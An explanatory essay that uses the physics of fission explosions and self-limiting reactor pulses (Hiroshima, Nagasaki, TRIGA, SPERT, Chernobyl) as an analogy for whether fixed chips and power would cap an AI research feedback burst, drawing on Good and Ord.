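# Fuel exhaustion and self-disassembly as limits on supercritical chain reactions, and whether fixed compute, chips and energy would cap an AI feedback burst

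## Basic terms for chain reactions and AI feedback

A chain reaction is a process in which each event sets off more events of the same kind. Nuclear fission is the standard example. A neutron enters the nucleus of a uranium or plutonium atom and the nucleus splits, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons, which can go on to split other nuclei. This growth can be extremely fast, but it always stops. A fission explosion blows its own fuel apart, a pulse of power in some reactors heats the core until the reaction dies down, and a power reactor slowly uses up its uranium. How fast a chain reaction grows is a separate question from what stops it and how large it has become by then.

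The same question arises for artificial intelligence. AI systems already do part of the work of building better AI systems. If they came to do most of it, each improvement would add to their capacity to make the next one, while the number of chips and the electricity supply might hardly change. Progress could then speed up by itself for a time. People disagree about whether fixed chips and power would stop it after a small gain or only after an enormous one.

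### Multiplication factor and generation time

The pace of a chain reaction depends partly on its *multiplication factor*, k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. This is lower than the number of neutrons released, because some neutrons escape from the material and others are absorbed by nuclei without splitting them. The opening chapter of *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (Glasstone and Dolan, 1977), a US government handbook, gives an example for uranium-235. Each fission releases about 2.5 neutrons, and if about 0.5 of a neutron is lost on average, two remain to cause new fissions, so k is about 2. At k = 1 the reaction continues at a constant level, and physicists call it *critical*. Below 1 it dies out. Above 1 it is *supercritical*, and each round of fissions is larger than the last.

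A classroom demonstration with mousetraps gives a picture of this. Someone covers a floor with set traps, balances two ping-pong balls on each, and drops in one more ball. One trap goes off, then two, four and eight, until balls fill the air. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *You Don't Have to Be a Mouse to Be Wary of Mousetraps*, points out that low walls around the floor would bring in the idea of k. If more than one of every two balls jumped the wall, the reaction would fizzle, and laying out more traps, or packing them closer, would keep it going. (The post's main purpose is to spoil the demonstration. Slow-motion video shows that flying traps set off most of the other traps, as if the fragments of a split nucleus went around splitting their neighbours, which never happens.)

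The *generation time* is the time that one round takes. In a fission chain that runs on fast neutrons it is about a hundred-millionth of a second. If N₀ is the number of neutrons at the start, the number after n rounds is

N = N₀ × kⁿ

and n is simply the elapsed time divided by the generation time. The time that the process needs to double is therefore

doubling time = generation time ÷ log₂(k).

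At k = 2 the process doubles every generation. At k = 4 it doubles in half a generation, and at k = 1.01 it takes about 70 generations. A process that grows by 10% a day doubles in about a week, while one that quadruples every year takes six months to double, so a process with a smaller gain per cycle can grow faster if its cycles are short enough.

Reactors show how much generation time matters. Most fission neutrons appear at once, but in uranium-235 about 0.65% come from the decay of fission products, seconds or minutes later. These delayed neutrons greatly lengthen the average generation time. In a typical uranium reactor with k at about 1.001, power takes 57 seconds to grow by a factor of 2.7. Without the delayed neutrons, it would take a tenth of a second at the same k, too fast for any operator or control-rod motor to respond.

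### Why the last rounds decide the total

If a process starts with one event and doubles each round, its first ten rounds contain 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 events, for a total of 1,023. The last round supplies about half the total, so stopping one round earlier would leave 511 events. The last seven rounds supply about 99%.

The same thing happens, more sharply, in a fission explosion. Glasstone and Dolan calculate that a chain starting from one neutron needs about 51 generations to release 0.1 kiloton (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT), but only about 58 to release 100 kilotons. So 99.9% of the energy comes out in the last seven generations, which take roughly 0.07 microseconds. The 99.9% is slightly higher than the 99% from the simple sum because they treat growth as continuous. A gain of one neutron per neutron per generation then compounds within the generation, like interest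 added daily instead of yearly, so the population grows by a factor of about 2.7 each generation instead of 2. By their formula, stopping one generation early would reduce the energy released by about 63%.

An *order of magnitude* (OOM) is a factor of ten, or a little more than three doublings. A doubling process that stops three or four rounds sooner therefore ends about an order of magnitude smaller. Even an observer who knew k and the generation time precisely could be wrong about the final size by a factor of ten because of a small error in predicting when the process would stop.

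### The same loop in AI research

The idea that AI might design better AI goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine "could design even better machines", and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought people would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine from "vast artificial neural circuitry", and that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject by Muehlhauser (2012), Good had described the mechanism as early as 1959.

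Good's argument shows that each machine could be better than the one before, but an explosion needs more than that. Suppose the first machine's successor is better by 10 points on some scale, the next by 5, the next by 2.5, and so on. Every machine outdoes its designer, yet the total gain never exceeds 20 points. The argument also does not cover how long each round takes or what the designers need besides intelligence. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* focuses on the factor missing in this example, the returns a machine gets from reinvesting its thinking in improving itself.

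AI improves through compute and software. *Compute* is the computing capacity available for training AI models, running them and testing ideas. *Software* is everything else: algorithms, data, training methods and ways of running models. A better algorithm may get the same result from half the computation, so the same chips do twice as much useful work. *Effective compute* is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A company can double its effective compute by doubling either its number of chips or the efficiency of its software.

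Suppose a company's chips can run 10,000 copies of an AI system that does research as well as a person. The copies look for ways to run the system with less computation, and after some months they halve the amount each copy needs. The same chips can then run 20,000 copies, which look for the next halving. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of such feedback loops, writes the amount of AI labour as compute times efficiency. The second halving comes sooner than the first only if the doubled workforce more than makes up for the problem getting harder. The problem gets harder because the easiest improvements have probably been made already. Twice as many researchers also tend to make less than twice the progress, because they duplicate one another's work.

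A *feedback burst* is a period in which AI-driven research makes AI progress speed up without growth in other inputs. Many authors use Good's phrase, "intelligence explosion", but "feedback burst" leaves open how far the process goes and what grows. In the example above, there are more copies of the same researcher, but none has become more intelligent. Ord says recent economic models likewise describe a "labour explosion". He regards them as something of a lower bound, because an AI system could also work on becoming more intelligent. The early signs of the feedback loop are modest by comparison. Ord's examples include AI systems that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and systems that help write the code for their successors.

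Ord also borrows the term "generation time" from nuclear physics to mean the time it takes to go once around a feedback loop. His example is the howl when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps a tenth of a second long. AI research contains many feedback loops with very different generation times. Rewriting the scaffold around a model (the program that feeds it tasks and tools) can take seconds, a better method of pretraining (the long first stage of training) takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades. The short loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same.

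The comparison with fission is limited because software improvements persist. A neutron disappears when it causes a fission, so a chain with k below 1 dies out. An AI loop that yields little will slow down, but its gains will remain, so the relevant question is whether each round brings as much improvement as the last, in as little time.

In a lump of uranium, k and the generation time stay nearly constant until the metal starts to expand, while AI research could change its own generation time. In an old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells, AI researchers repeatedly double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord's main result is that a loop can reach infinity in a finite time only if its generation time falls towards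 zero fast enough. If the generation time has any fixed minimum, growth may still be faster than exponential, but it stays finite at every date. He thinks a minimum is very likely, since most steps in research need some time however fast the researcher thinks.

### How growth ends

Self-feeding growth can end because the process uses up a stock that it cannot replace, as when a reactor core consumes its uranium or a floor of mousetraps has no set traps left. It can also end because the process destroys the conditions it needs. In a fission explosion, the energy released drives the fuel outward, neutrons escape more easily from the thinner material, and k falls below 1 while much of the fuel remains unsplit. The process may also weaken itself gradually as it grows, as when crowding slows a growing population or heat lowers k in a reactor pulse. An observer who measures the stock beforehand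 can calculate the final size of a process that will exhaust it, but a process that destroys the conditions it needs may stop with nearly all of its stock unused.

The simplest description of growth that weakens itself is the *logistic curve*, which looks like a stretched letter S. It starts out almost exactly like an exponential, bends over at the middle, and then flattens towards a plateau. Its equation is

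dN/dt = aN(1 − N/M)

N is the size of the process, a is its growth rate when it is small, and M is the height of the plateau. Only the term in brackets slows growth. When N is 1% of M, the process grows at 99% of the rate it would have without a limit. At half of M it grows at 50% of that rate, and at 90% of M it grows at 10%. The table compares a process that starts at 1 and doubles every round forever with one that starts the same way but has a plateau of 1,000.

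| Round | Doubling without limit | Logistic curve, plateau at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 891 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 |

At round 5 the two columns differ by about 3%, too little for rough measurements to detect. By round 13 they differ by a factor of nine, and more than three quarters of the total logistic growth has happened in the six rounds since round 7. Raising the plateau tenfold, to 10,000, would delay the bend by only about three rounds. Early data are therefore a poor guide to the height of a plateau, and estimating it requires studying what limits the growth.

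Real processes follow the logistic equation only loosely. In a fission explosion, the running total of fissions follows an S-curve, and the expansion of the metal determines its height. The number of neutrons present at any one time, however, rises and then collapses. Ord allows for any braking term that starts small and eventually cancels the growth. In AI, that term might reflect a *ceiling*, a level of software or hardware efficiency beyond which no further improvement is possible. It might equally come from the difficulty of managing a larger and more complicated system, in which case progress would stall well short of the best possible design.

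A minimum generation time limits the speed of growth but not its height. Ord combines the two limits into a sequence that he finds plausible. Human researchers first drive progress at a steady exponential rate. AI then takes over more and more of the work, the generation time shrinks, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time can shrink no further, progress becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate set by machine speed, until it nears a ceiling and flattens. He gives no dates or heights for the sequence. He thinks the faster exponential phase could be dangerous wherever the ceiling lies, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human-only progress into each year.

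## Why a fission explosion leaves most of its fuel unburned

Physicists use the word *disassembly* for the way a fission explosion ends, by blowing its own fuel apart. Between 1 and 2% of the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb split in August 1945 before the reaction died, and about a sixth of the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb three days later. (Physicists often call nuclei that have split "burned", although nothing burns in the ordinary sense.)

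### Fission against expansion

Expansion ends the chain reaction early because it lets more neutrons escape, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account, published in August 1945. An explosion that splits 1 or 2% of the fuel changes the fuel's makeup little but lowers its density a great deal, so a much larger share of neutrons escapes.

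If a ball of material swells until its radius is 10% larger, the same nuclei fill a third more space, and a neutron flying from the centre to the surface passes about 17% fewer of them. Some neutrons that would have caused a fission now escape instead, so k drops. With enough swelling, k reaches 1 and the neutron population, which has grown in every generation until then, peaks. Fissions continue for a short while in dwindling numbers as the fuel keeps spreading.

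The core heats up well before it expands much. The two fragments of a split nucleus fly apart at great speed and heat the metal by colliding with the atoms around them. One fission releases tens of millions of times the energy needed to pull one atom out of solid metal, so by the time one nucleus in a million has split, the metal is already a very hot gas under enormous pressure. At that point the total number of fissions must still double about 14 times to reach the 1 or 2% of nuclei that split in the Hiroshima bomb. The reaction can continue because matter takes time to move, even under such pressure. For a few more generations the nuclei are still nearly where they were in the solid metal, so neutrons keep splitting them.

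How much of the fuel burns therefore depends only on the ratio of two speeds. The Smyth Report describes these as how fast neutrons from the first fissions reach and split other nuclei, and how fast the bomb flies apart. Most reactors use slow neutrons, and each generation takes far longer than in a fast chain. The Smyth Report notes that a slow-neutron chain would produce only a feeble explosion, because the material would have time to move apart after the reaction had grown much less.

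### How the question arose during the war

The first researchers had more basic worries than efficiency. According to the Smyth Report's chapter on the years to 1941, the most pressing question in the early summer of 1940 was whether a chain reaction was possible under any circumstances. Researchers also needed to know whether uranium-235 could be separated on a large scale and whether they could get the other materials in sufficient purity and quantity. Much of the early physics also concerned reactors, which everyone took for granted must not blow up.

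Physicists began to ask how far an explosion would get once they turned to the bomb itself, and they made some preliminary studies in 1941. In the summer of 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a group of theorists at the University of California to take the work further. They and their colleagues had settled the general principles, including the competition between fission and expansion, before the laboratory existed, but not the numbers. The Smyth Report calls the information available in April 1943 "preliminary and inaccurate" and lists efficiency among the subjects that urgently needed more theoretical work.

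Theorists could work out fairly easily how much the material must expand before the reaction stops, because k at a given density depends mostly on geometry and on measured properties of the nuclei. Calculating how long that expansion takes, and how far the reaction gets in the meantime, was much harder. The pressure at any moment depends on the energy already released, which depends on how many neutrons have escaped so far, which in turn depends on how far the pressure has already pushed the material. The theorists also had to know how matter behaves at temperatures and pressures that no laboratory could produce. The Smyth Report mentions a great deal of work on this *equation of state* (the relation between a material's pressure, density and temperature), and calculations of how the parts of the bomb expand during and after the chain reaction.

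At the first nuclear test, in New Mexico in July 1945, the physicist Enrico Fermi watched from about ten miles away and dropped small pieces of paper as the blast wave passed. The wave carried them about two and a half metres, and from this he estimated that the explosion had released 10 kilotons of energy. Later estimates put it at about 20 kilotons.

### The shares burned in 1945

Nobody could weigh the unsplit fuel afterwards, so the published shares of fuel that split are calculated by dividing the energy the explosion released by the energy that complete fission would have released. Any error in the energy released therefore causes an equal percentage error in the share. For Nagasaki, that energy is fairly well established at 21 kilotons, with an outside margin of about 10%. The Hiroshima figure is less certain because scientists have no measurement as good as those they made of other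 explosions. They have had to combine indirect evidence from burns and blast damage in the city, readings from pressure gauges dropped by parachute, and the radioactivity that neutrons left in sulphur. Most of this evidence points to about 15 kilotons, with an outside margin of about 20%.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Little Boy and Fat Man* (2014) says that 1.38% of the Hiroshima bomb's uranium fissioned. That figure is more precise than the evidence allows, since a 20% margin of error on the energy alone would give a range of about 1.1% to 1.7%. Gizmodo's *Less than two percent of the Hiroshima bomb’s uranium actually detonated* quotes a radio interview in which the author Eric Schlosser said that about 99% of the uranium did not take part, and also that "maybe two percent" did. A caption published by Google Arts & Culture implies a share of less than 2%. The figures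 differ partly because the museum divides by all the uranium in the bomb, while the caption divides by only the uranium-235, the isotope that did nearly all the splitting. Dividing by a smaller total gives a larger share for the same explosion.

The museum's page supports two slightly different figures for the share of plutonium that split in the Nagasaki bomb. It describes the bomb as ten times as efficient as the Hiroshima bomb, which would mean about 14%, but the amounts it gives for the plutonium contained and split work out at about 16%. The difference is not much larger than the uncertainty in the energy released. "About a sixth" is a fair summary, and either figure leaves more than four fifths of the plutonium unsplit.

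### How many doublings short

These shares look like very different results, and in terms of fuel they are. In terms of growth they are close. If a process has burned a share s of its fuel, the number of further doublings it would need to burn all of it is

doublings short = log₂(1 ÷ s)

The Hiroshima bomb burned 1.5% of its fuel, or one part in 67. Six more doublings would have multiplied that by 64, so the reaction stopped about six doublings before it would have used all the fuel. The Nagasaki bomb burned a sixth of its fuel. Two more doublings would have brought that to two thirds, and three would have required more fuel than the bomb held, so the reaction stopped between two and three doublings short.

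| Share of fuel split | Basis of the figure | Doublings short |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Hiroshima, low end | 6.6 |
| 1.38% | Hiroshima, museum's figure | 6.2 |
| 1.5% | Hiroshima, middle of the range | 6.1 |
| 2% | Hiroshima, high end | 5.6 |
| 14% | Nagasaki, "ten times" Hiroshima | 2.8 |
| One sixth | Nagasaki, from amounts of plutonium | 2.6 |

The dispute over Hiroshima hardly matters when measured in doublings. The difference between 1% and 2% of the fuel is one doubling, and the 20% margin on the energy changes the count by at most about a third of a doubling.

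Six doublings is also a small part of the whole reaction. In *Alex Wellerstein's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, recorded in 2013), the nuclear weapons historian says a 20-kiloton explosion takes about eighty generations of doubling from the first fission. This is consistent with Glasstone and Dolan's 51 to 58 generations, each a growth of 2.7 times, which amount to between 74 and 84 doublings. So the Hiroshima reaction completed about 80 of the 86 doublings that would have consumed its fuel, or 93%, but burned only 1.5% of the uranium. With Glasstone and Dolan's generation time of a hundred-millionth of a second, the six missing doublings would have taken about 0.04 microseconds.

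That time is a little too short, because it assumes that growth continues at full speed until the fuel is gone. Once half the nuclei have split, a neutron has only half as many left to hit, so k falls even if nothing has moved. The last doubling would therefore have been slower than the ones before it, and some fuel would have remained unsplit even if the bomb had never flown apart. With only 1.5% of the fuel split, though, depletion did almost nothing to stop the Hiroshima reaction. At Nagasaki it played a larger but still secondary part.

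### What sets the size of the burst

Suppose a process uses one unit of a million-unit stock in its first round and doubles its use every round. After ten rounds it has used about a thousand units, enough to start pushing its material apart. The material takes four more rounds to spread far enough to end the process, which by then has used about 16,000 units, or 1.6% of the stock.

If the stock doubles to two million and nothing else changes, the process still stops at 16,000, because it never came near using up the first million. The share burned falls to 0.8%. If the stock stays at one million but the material holds together for three rounds longer, the total rises to about 131,000, or 13%. With the original delay and rounds half as long, eight rounds fit into the time that four took before, and the total is about 262,000, or 26%. The size of the burst depends on how many rounds fit in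 before the conditions fail, and each extra round doubles it.

The example simplifies real explosions in two ways. In a real explosion, the amount of fuel affects how easily neutrons escape, and so helps to set k. The material also expands faster as more energy is released, rather than taking a fixed time, so each doubling of the energy is harder to fit in than the last. A limit that comes from a reaction's own output is therefore hard to outrun, because faster growth also brings the limit on sooner.

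Disassembly stops a chain reaction by ending the conditions it needs, while most of the fuel remains. Most of the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb could still fission after the explosion, but it was scattered through the air, where a neutron was unlikely to hit another uranium nucleus. Disassembly is permanent, unlike the end of a self-limiting reactor pulse, because a reactor core stays in place and can go critical again when it cools. The closest AI equivalent to disassembly would be a feedback burst that provoked people into shutting it down while its chips and power supply were still intact.

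Predicting the yield from the amount of fuel alone would have given a figure about six times too high for Nagasaki and about seventy times too high for Hiroshima. A better estimate has to come from calculating how quickly the growing chain reaction destroys the conditions it needs, which was the hard half of the wartime calculation.

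## How reactors limit their own power

Heat can stop a chain reaction without moving the fuel. In most reactors k falls as the fuel warms, so a sudden surge of power dies away on its own. Physicists deliberately trigger such surges in some small research reactors, and a short calculation predicts their size fairly well. Slower limits act over hours and years, as some fission products absorb neutrons and the fuel runs down.

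### Reactivity and the prompt threshold

Engineers describe how far a reactor is from the critical point by its *reactivity*:

reactivity = (k − 1) ÷ k

Reactivity is zero when the reactor is critical, positive above that point and negative below it. Close to critical, it is almost equal to k − 1. At k = 1.01, for example, it is just under 0.01.

Physicists call the neutrons that appear at the moment of fission *prompt*. While the reactivity is smaller than the delayed neutrons' share of the total, prompt neutrons alone cannot keep the chain going, so growth depends on the delayed ones. Above that threshold, called *prompt critical*, the chain reaction can grow on prompt neutrons alone. Physicists measure reactivity in *dollars*, where one dollar takes a reactor from critical to prompt critical.

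Much of the evidence on self-limiting surges comes from the TRIGA, a research reactor that the US company General Atomics developed in the 1950s. About 60 have operated around the world. In *Reactor Physics of Pulsing*, a lecture on the reactor at Ljubljana in Slovenia, Ravnik puts one dollar at a reactivity of about 0.007 and the prompt generation time at 40 microseconds. The delayed neutrons take about ten seconds on average to appear. At a reactivity of $2, each prompt generation is therefore 0.7% larger than the one before. Power doubles every 99 generations, or about four thousandths of a second.

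### Why hot fuel lowers k

Most reactor fuel is largely uranium-238, which rarely splits when a slow neutron hits it but absorbs neutrons very strongly at certain neutron energies, called *resonances*. A neutron loses energy in steps as it bounces around the core, and if its energy falls to a resonance, uranium-238 may absorb it without splitting.

Heating the fuel makes its nuclei vibrate faster. A neutron that would have just missed a resonance may now meet a nucleus moving at the right speed towards or away from it, so each resonance covers a wider band of energies. This is the *Doppler effect*. The resonance also gets weaker at its centre, but this hardly matters because the fuel was already absorbing nearly every neutron there. Overall, the fuel captures more neutrons, fewer cause fissions, and k drops.

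Doppler absorption provides most of the feedback in the uranium oxide fuel of ordinary power stations, but less than half of it in a TRIGA. General Atomics mixes the TRIGA's uranium with zirconium hydride, whose hydrogen slows the neutrons down. When the hydride is hot, its vibrating hydrogen atoms can speed neutrons back up. Faster neutrons travel further before a uranium nucleus absorbs them, so more of them end up in the water or outside the core. *TRIGA Reactor Characteristics*, a training module from the International Atomic Energy Agency, attributes only about 15% of the feedback in a steel-clad TRIGA core to the Doppler effect. Svajger, Calic and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of reactor pulse experiments*, calculated a share of between 15% and 30% for the Ljubljana reactor, depending on temperature.

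Both effects act almost instantly, since fission heats the same material that slows and absorbs the neutrons. In the TRIGA, reactivity falls by about 0.0001, or one and a half cents, for each degree the fuel warms.

### The pulse model

To make a pulse, operators hold a TRIGA just critical at about 100 watts, then use compressed air to shoot one control rod out of the core in about a tenth of a second. Control rods absorb neutrons, so removing one adds reactivity. If this adds more than a dollar, the power rises rapidly.

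A model named after the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Lothar Nordheim describes the pulse that follows (a closely related version is named after G. E. Hansen). It assumes that the rod leaves instantly, that delayed neutrons contribute nothing during the pulse, and that no heat escapes from the fuel. It also treats the core as a single point and the strength of the feedback as constant.

Let P be the power, E the energy released so far, and Λ the prompt generation time. Let ρ be the *prompt reactivity* that the rod adds, meaning the part above one dollar. Without feedback, each generation would multiply the number of neutrons by 1 + ρ, and power would grow exponentially at the rate ρ/Λ. Feedback reduces the prompt reactivity by a constant γ for each unit of energy released, so the growth rate shrinks as the fuel heats:

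dP/dt = P × (ρ − γE) ÷ Λ

Power is the rate at which energy comes out, so P = dE/dt. Dividing the first equation by P gives the change in power for each extra unit of energy:

dP/dE = (ρ − γE) ÷ Λ

Adding up these changes from the start of the pulse, when E is zero and the power is negligible, gives

P = (ρE − ½γE²) ÷ Λ

Power peaks at E = ρ/γ, when feedback has cancelled all of the prompt reactivity. The core is still full of neutrons, so fissions go on heating the fuel even though each prompt generation is now smaller than the last. Power returns to zero at E = 2ρ/γ, so the total energy released is exactly twice the energy released by the time power peaks. Feedback has then removed 2ρ of reactivity, and the reactor, which began ρ above prompt critical, ends ρ below it.

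With M for the final energy 2ρ/γ, the same equation becomes

dE/dt = (ρ/Λ) × E × (1 − E/M)

which is the logistic equation. The energy released follows an S-curve with its plateau at M.

The generation time affects the speed of the pulse but does not affect M. Halving it doubles the growth rate and the peak power, which is ρ²/(2γΛ), but the pulse lasts half as long and releases the same energy. The IAEA module describes a more highly enriched fuel, made by General Atomics, that shortened the prompt neutron lifetime from 39 to 19 microseconds. This gave higher and narrower pulses for the same added reactivity, without changing the energy released or the fuel temperature.

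In a fission explosion, a faster chain reaction burns more fuel only because the metal takes time to spread. If AI research had an instant brake like the TRIGA reactor's, with each gain making the next one harder by a fixed amount, faster researchers would only reach the same plateau sooner.

### A pulse in numbers

In a $2 pulse with the Ljubljana values, the prompt reactivity is 0.007 and the generation time is 40 microseconds, so power at first grows by a factor of 2.7 every 5.7 milliseconds. With the IAEA figure of 0.0001 of reactivity lost per degree, the fuel must warm by an average of 70 °C to cancel that prompt reactivity, and it ends up 140 °C warmer than it began.

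Converting temperature to energy requires the fuel's heat capacity. *Maximum Reactivity Insertion*, a safety analysis of a different TRIGA core, gives about 74,000 joules per degree at room temperature. With that figure, the model gives a peak power of about 450 megawatts and a total energy release of about 10.4 megajoules. Starting from 100 watts, power peaks about a tenth of a second after the rod leaves.

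| Time from peak (milliseconds) | Power (megawatts) | Energy so far (megajoules) | Average warming (°C) | Reactivity above prompt critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 1.7 | 0.01 | 0.1 | +$1.00 |
| −20 | 52 | 0.3 | 4 | +$0.94 |
| −10 | 229 | 1.5 | 21 | +$0.70 |
| 0 | 454 | 5.2 | 70 | 0 |
| +10 | 229 | 8.8 | 119 | −$0.70 |
| +20 | 52 | 10.1 | 136 | −$0.94 |
| +40 | 1.7 | 10.4 | 140 | −$1.00 |

Twenty milliseconds before the peak, the feedback has offset only 6% of the prompt reactivity, and the power curve still looks almost exactly exponential. Nearly all of the warming happens in the next 40 milliseconds.

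A $2 pulse ends at zero reactivity because it leaves the reactor one dollar below prompt critical, which is the ordinary critical point. After a smaller pulse, the reactor is still slightly supercritical and settles at a modest steady power. After a larger one, it is subcritical but would return to power as the fuel cooled. Ravnik gives both as reasons why operators reinsert the control rods about five seconds after a pulse.

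The pulse uses almost none of the fuel. Splitting one gram of uranium releases about 82,000 megajoules, so the pulse's 10.4 megajoules come from about an eighth of a milligram, in a core that holds at least two kilograms of uranium-235. The amount of uranium split would have to double about 24 more times to use up the fuel, compared with about six more times for the Hiroshima bomb.

### The model against measurements

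The IAEA module includes the record of a $1.994 TRIGA pulse from January 2003. Power peaked at 523 megawatts, the total energy was 12.6 megajoules, and the pulse was 21.7 milliseconds wide at half its peak power. The calculation above underestimates the peak and the energy by about 15% and the width by about 7%, which is reasonable given that it combines constants from three reactors.

A stricter test uses no constants from other sources. In the model, the total energy always equals four times the peak power multiplied by the *period*, the time that power takes to grow by a factor of 2.7 at the start. The shortest period in the record is 6.38 milliseconds, so the total should be 13.4 megajoules, about 6% above the measured energy.

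Researchers at Ljubljana have collected every pulse experiment on their reactor since 1991. They built a fuller model to see what the simple one leaves out, adding delayed neutrons, the time the rod takes to leave, heat escaping from the fuel, and properties that change with temperature. *Evaluation of Approximations in Reactor Pulse* (2021) and Svajger and colleagues both report that the simple model gives a higher peak and a lower total energy than the fuller one. Part of the energy it omits comes from delayed neutrons, which sustain a tail of fissions after the prompt pulse has ended. Leonard (1971) added this tail to the model and compared the result with TRIGA pulses from $1.00 to $3.21. He found that the tail starts at nearly the same power whatever the size of the pulse.

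Errors in the inputs can distort the result more than the model's simplifications do. Svajger and colleagues estimate that if every input had an independent uncertainty of 10%, the peak power of a $3 pulse would be uncertain by 59%. *Evaluation of the Fuchs-Nordheim model including heat capacity variation* (Barros, Cabral and colleagues, 2026) gives a peak of 297 megawatts for a $3 pulse, while the Ljubljana group's figure is about 1,200. Barros and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in reactor constants. They assumed a generation time of 100 microseconds, compared with 40 for the Ljubljana group. Peak power is inversely proportional to generation time, so this accounts for a factor of 2.5 in the roughly fourfold gap.

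Their main interest was the heat capacity of the fuel, which rises with temperature. Including that rise increased their calculated peak by about 10%. The IAEA module reports the opposite for a $3 pulse in a General Atomics reactor, where assuming a constant heat capacity gave a peak about 20% higher. The direction of the effect presumably depends on which constant value the modeller chooses. Neither correction is large compared with the uncertainty in the other inputs.

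### When the feedback comes too late

From the 1950s the United States ran the Special Power Excursion Reactor Tests (SPERT) in Idaho to find out how large a power surge a reactor could end by itself. According to the Idaho National Laboratory, the tests regularly pushed reactors far past normal safety limits to learn where those limits should be. Many of the cores had thin plates of aluminium and highly enriched uranium, with water between them. Such fuel contains little uranium-238, so the Doppler effect is weak. Day (2006) reanalysed the old data in a doctoral thesis, *The Use of Experimental Data in an MTR-Type Nuclear Reactor Safety Analysis*, and concluded that steam mainly limited the fast surges in these cores. Boiling drives water out from between the plates, which leaves less water to slow the neutrons, so fewer of them cause fission.

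Day found the surges highly predictable across cores of different sizes and plate spacings. Their period was a good predictor of their severity, and the damage came at periods below 10 milliseconds. Steam feedback has a delay that TRIGA fuel avoids, because heat has to pass through the plate and boil the water before k falls. The shorter the period, the more the power grows during that delay.

In November 1962 the SPERT team destroyed a plate core on purpose. *Report of the SPERT I Destructive Test Program* (Miller, Sola and McCardell, 1964) describes the final test, in which adding about $3.50 of reactivity gave a period of 3.2 milliseconds. The test released about 31 megajoules, roughly the energy from burning a litre of petrol. If the surge had the shape the simple model predicts, its power peaked at around 2,400 megawatts. The feedback ended the surge, but about 15 milliseconds after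 the peak, the heat left in the plates caused a steam explosion, and its pressure pulse demolished the core.

A second SPERT I core used rods of uranium oxide with low enrichment, and therefore plenty of uranium-238. *Self-Limiting Power Excursion Tests of a Water-Moderated Low-Enrichment UO2 Core* covers periods from 30 seconds down to 3.2 milliseconds. In the slow surges, loss of water and the Doppler effect both helped to shut the reactor down. In the fastest ones the heat had no time to leave the rods, and the Doppler effect did nearly all the work. Even so, some rods failed. The IAEA module compares the damage in several kinds of core:

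| Fuel | Reactivity added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium-uranium plates, ordinary water | about $2.40 | Damaged plates |
| Aluminium-uranium plates, ordinary water | about $3.60 | Violent destruction of the core |
| Aluminium-uranium plates, heavy water | about $3.50 | Melted fuel |
| Uranium oxide in steel | about $2.70 | Two ruptured elements, 140 to 150 bent |
| Standard TRIGA | $4.00, many times | No damage |

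Even TRIGA fuel will overheat before the feedback catches up if the reactivity addition is large enough, because the average warming is proportional to the prompt reactivity. *Maximum Reactivity Insertion* takes 1,100 °C as the safe limit at the hottest point, and finds that an accidental addition of up to $1.90 carries no risk of damage. This is far below the $4 pulses in the table, but the analysis is deliberately pessimistic. It uses heavily used fuel, whose feedback strengthens less as it heats, and assumes that the hottest point warms 3.69 times as much as the average. It also ignores any strengthening of the feedback during the surge. The true limit for that core is probably well above $1.90.

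### Feedback that pushes the wrong way

Some designs make a surge worse. In an example from the IAEA module, a core has more water than it needs to slow its neutrons. As the water warms and becomes less dense, it absorbs fewer neutrons, so reactivity rises. The feedback turns negative once the water's density falls below the level at which reactivity peaks.

The reactors at Chernobyl had this problem to a dangerous degree. They used graphite to slow the neutrons and water to carry away the heat, so the water's main effect on the chain reaction was to absorb neutrons. When water turned to steam, k rose, which raised the power and made more steam. The Doppler effect outweighed this at normal power but not at low power. In April 1986, during a test at low power, the operators had withdrawn nearly all the control rods. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, graphite sections attached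 to the rods first displaced water low in the core, which added more reactivity. The power surge burst the fuel, and explosions tore the reactor open.

Disassembly therefore ended that surge, after the built-in feedback had failed to.

### Steady power and xenon

A power station spends nearly all its working life at k = 1. Fresh fuel could support a higher k, so operators hold back the surplus with control rods and other absorbers and release it as needed. The temperature feedback then sets the power level. In a TRIGA, raising the power by one kilowatt takes about a quarter of a cent of reactivity. If an operator adds 50 cents and leaves the rods alone, the power settles about 200 kilowatts higher, once the warmer fuel has offset the added reactivity. *Numerical simulation of non-steady state neutron kinetics of the TRIGA Mark II* (2013) found that the Vienna reactor overshoots its new level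 before settling.

At this steady plateau, water carries the heat away, so feedback caps the power while the total energy released keeps growing for years. During a pulse, the heat stays in the fuel, so feedback caps the total energy.

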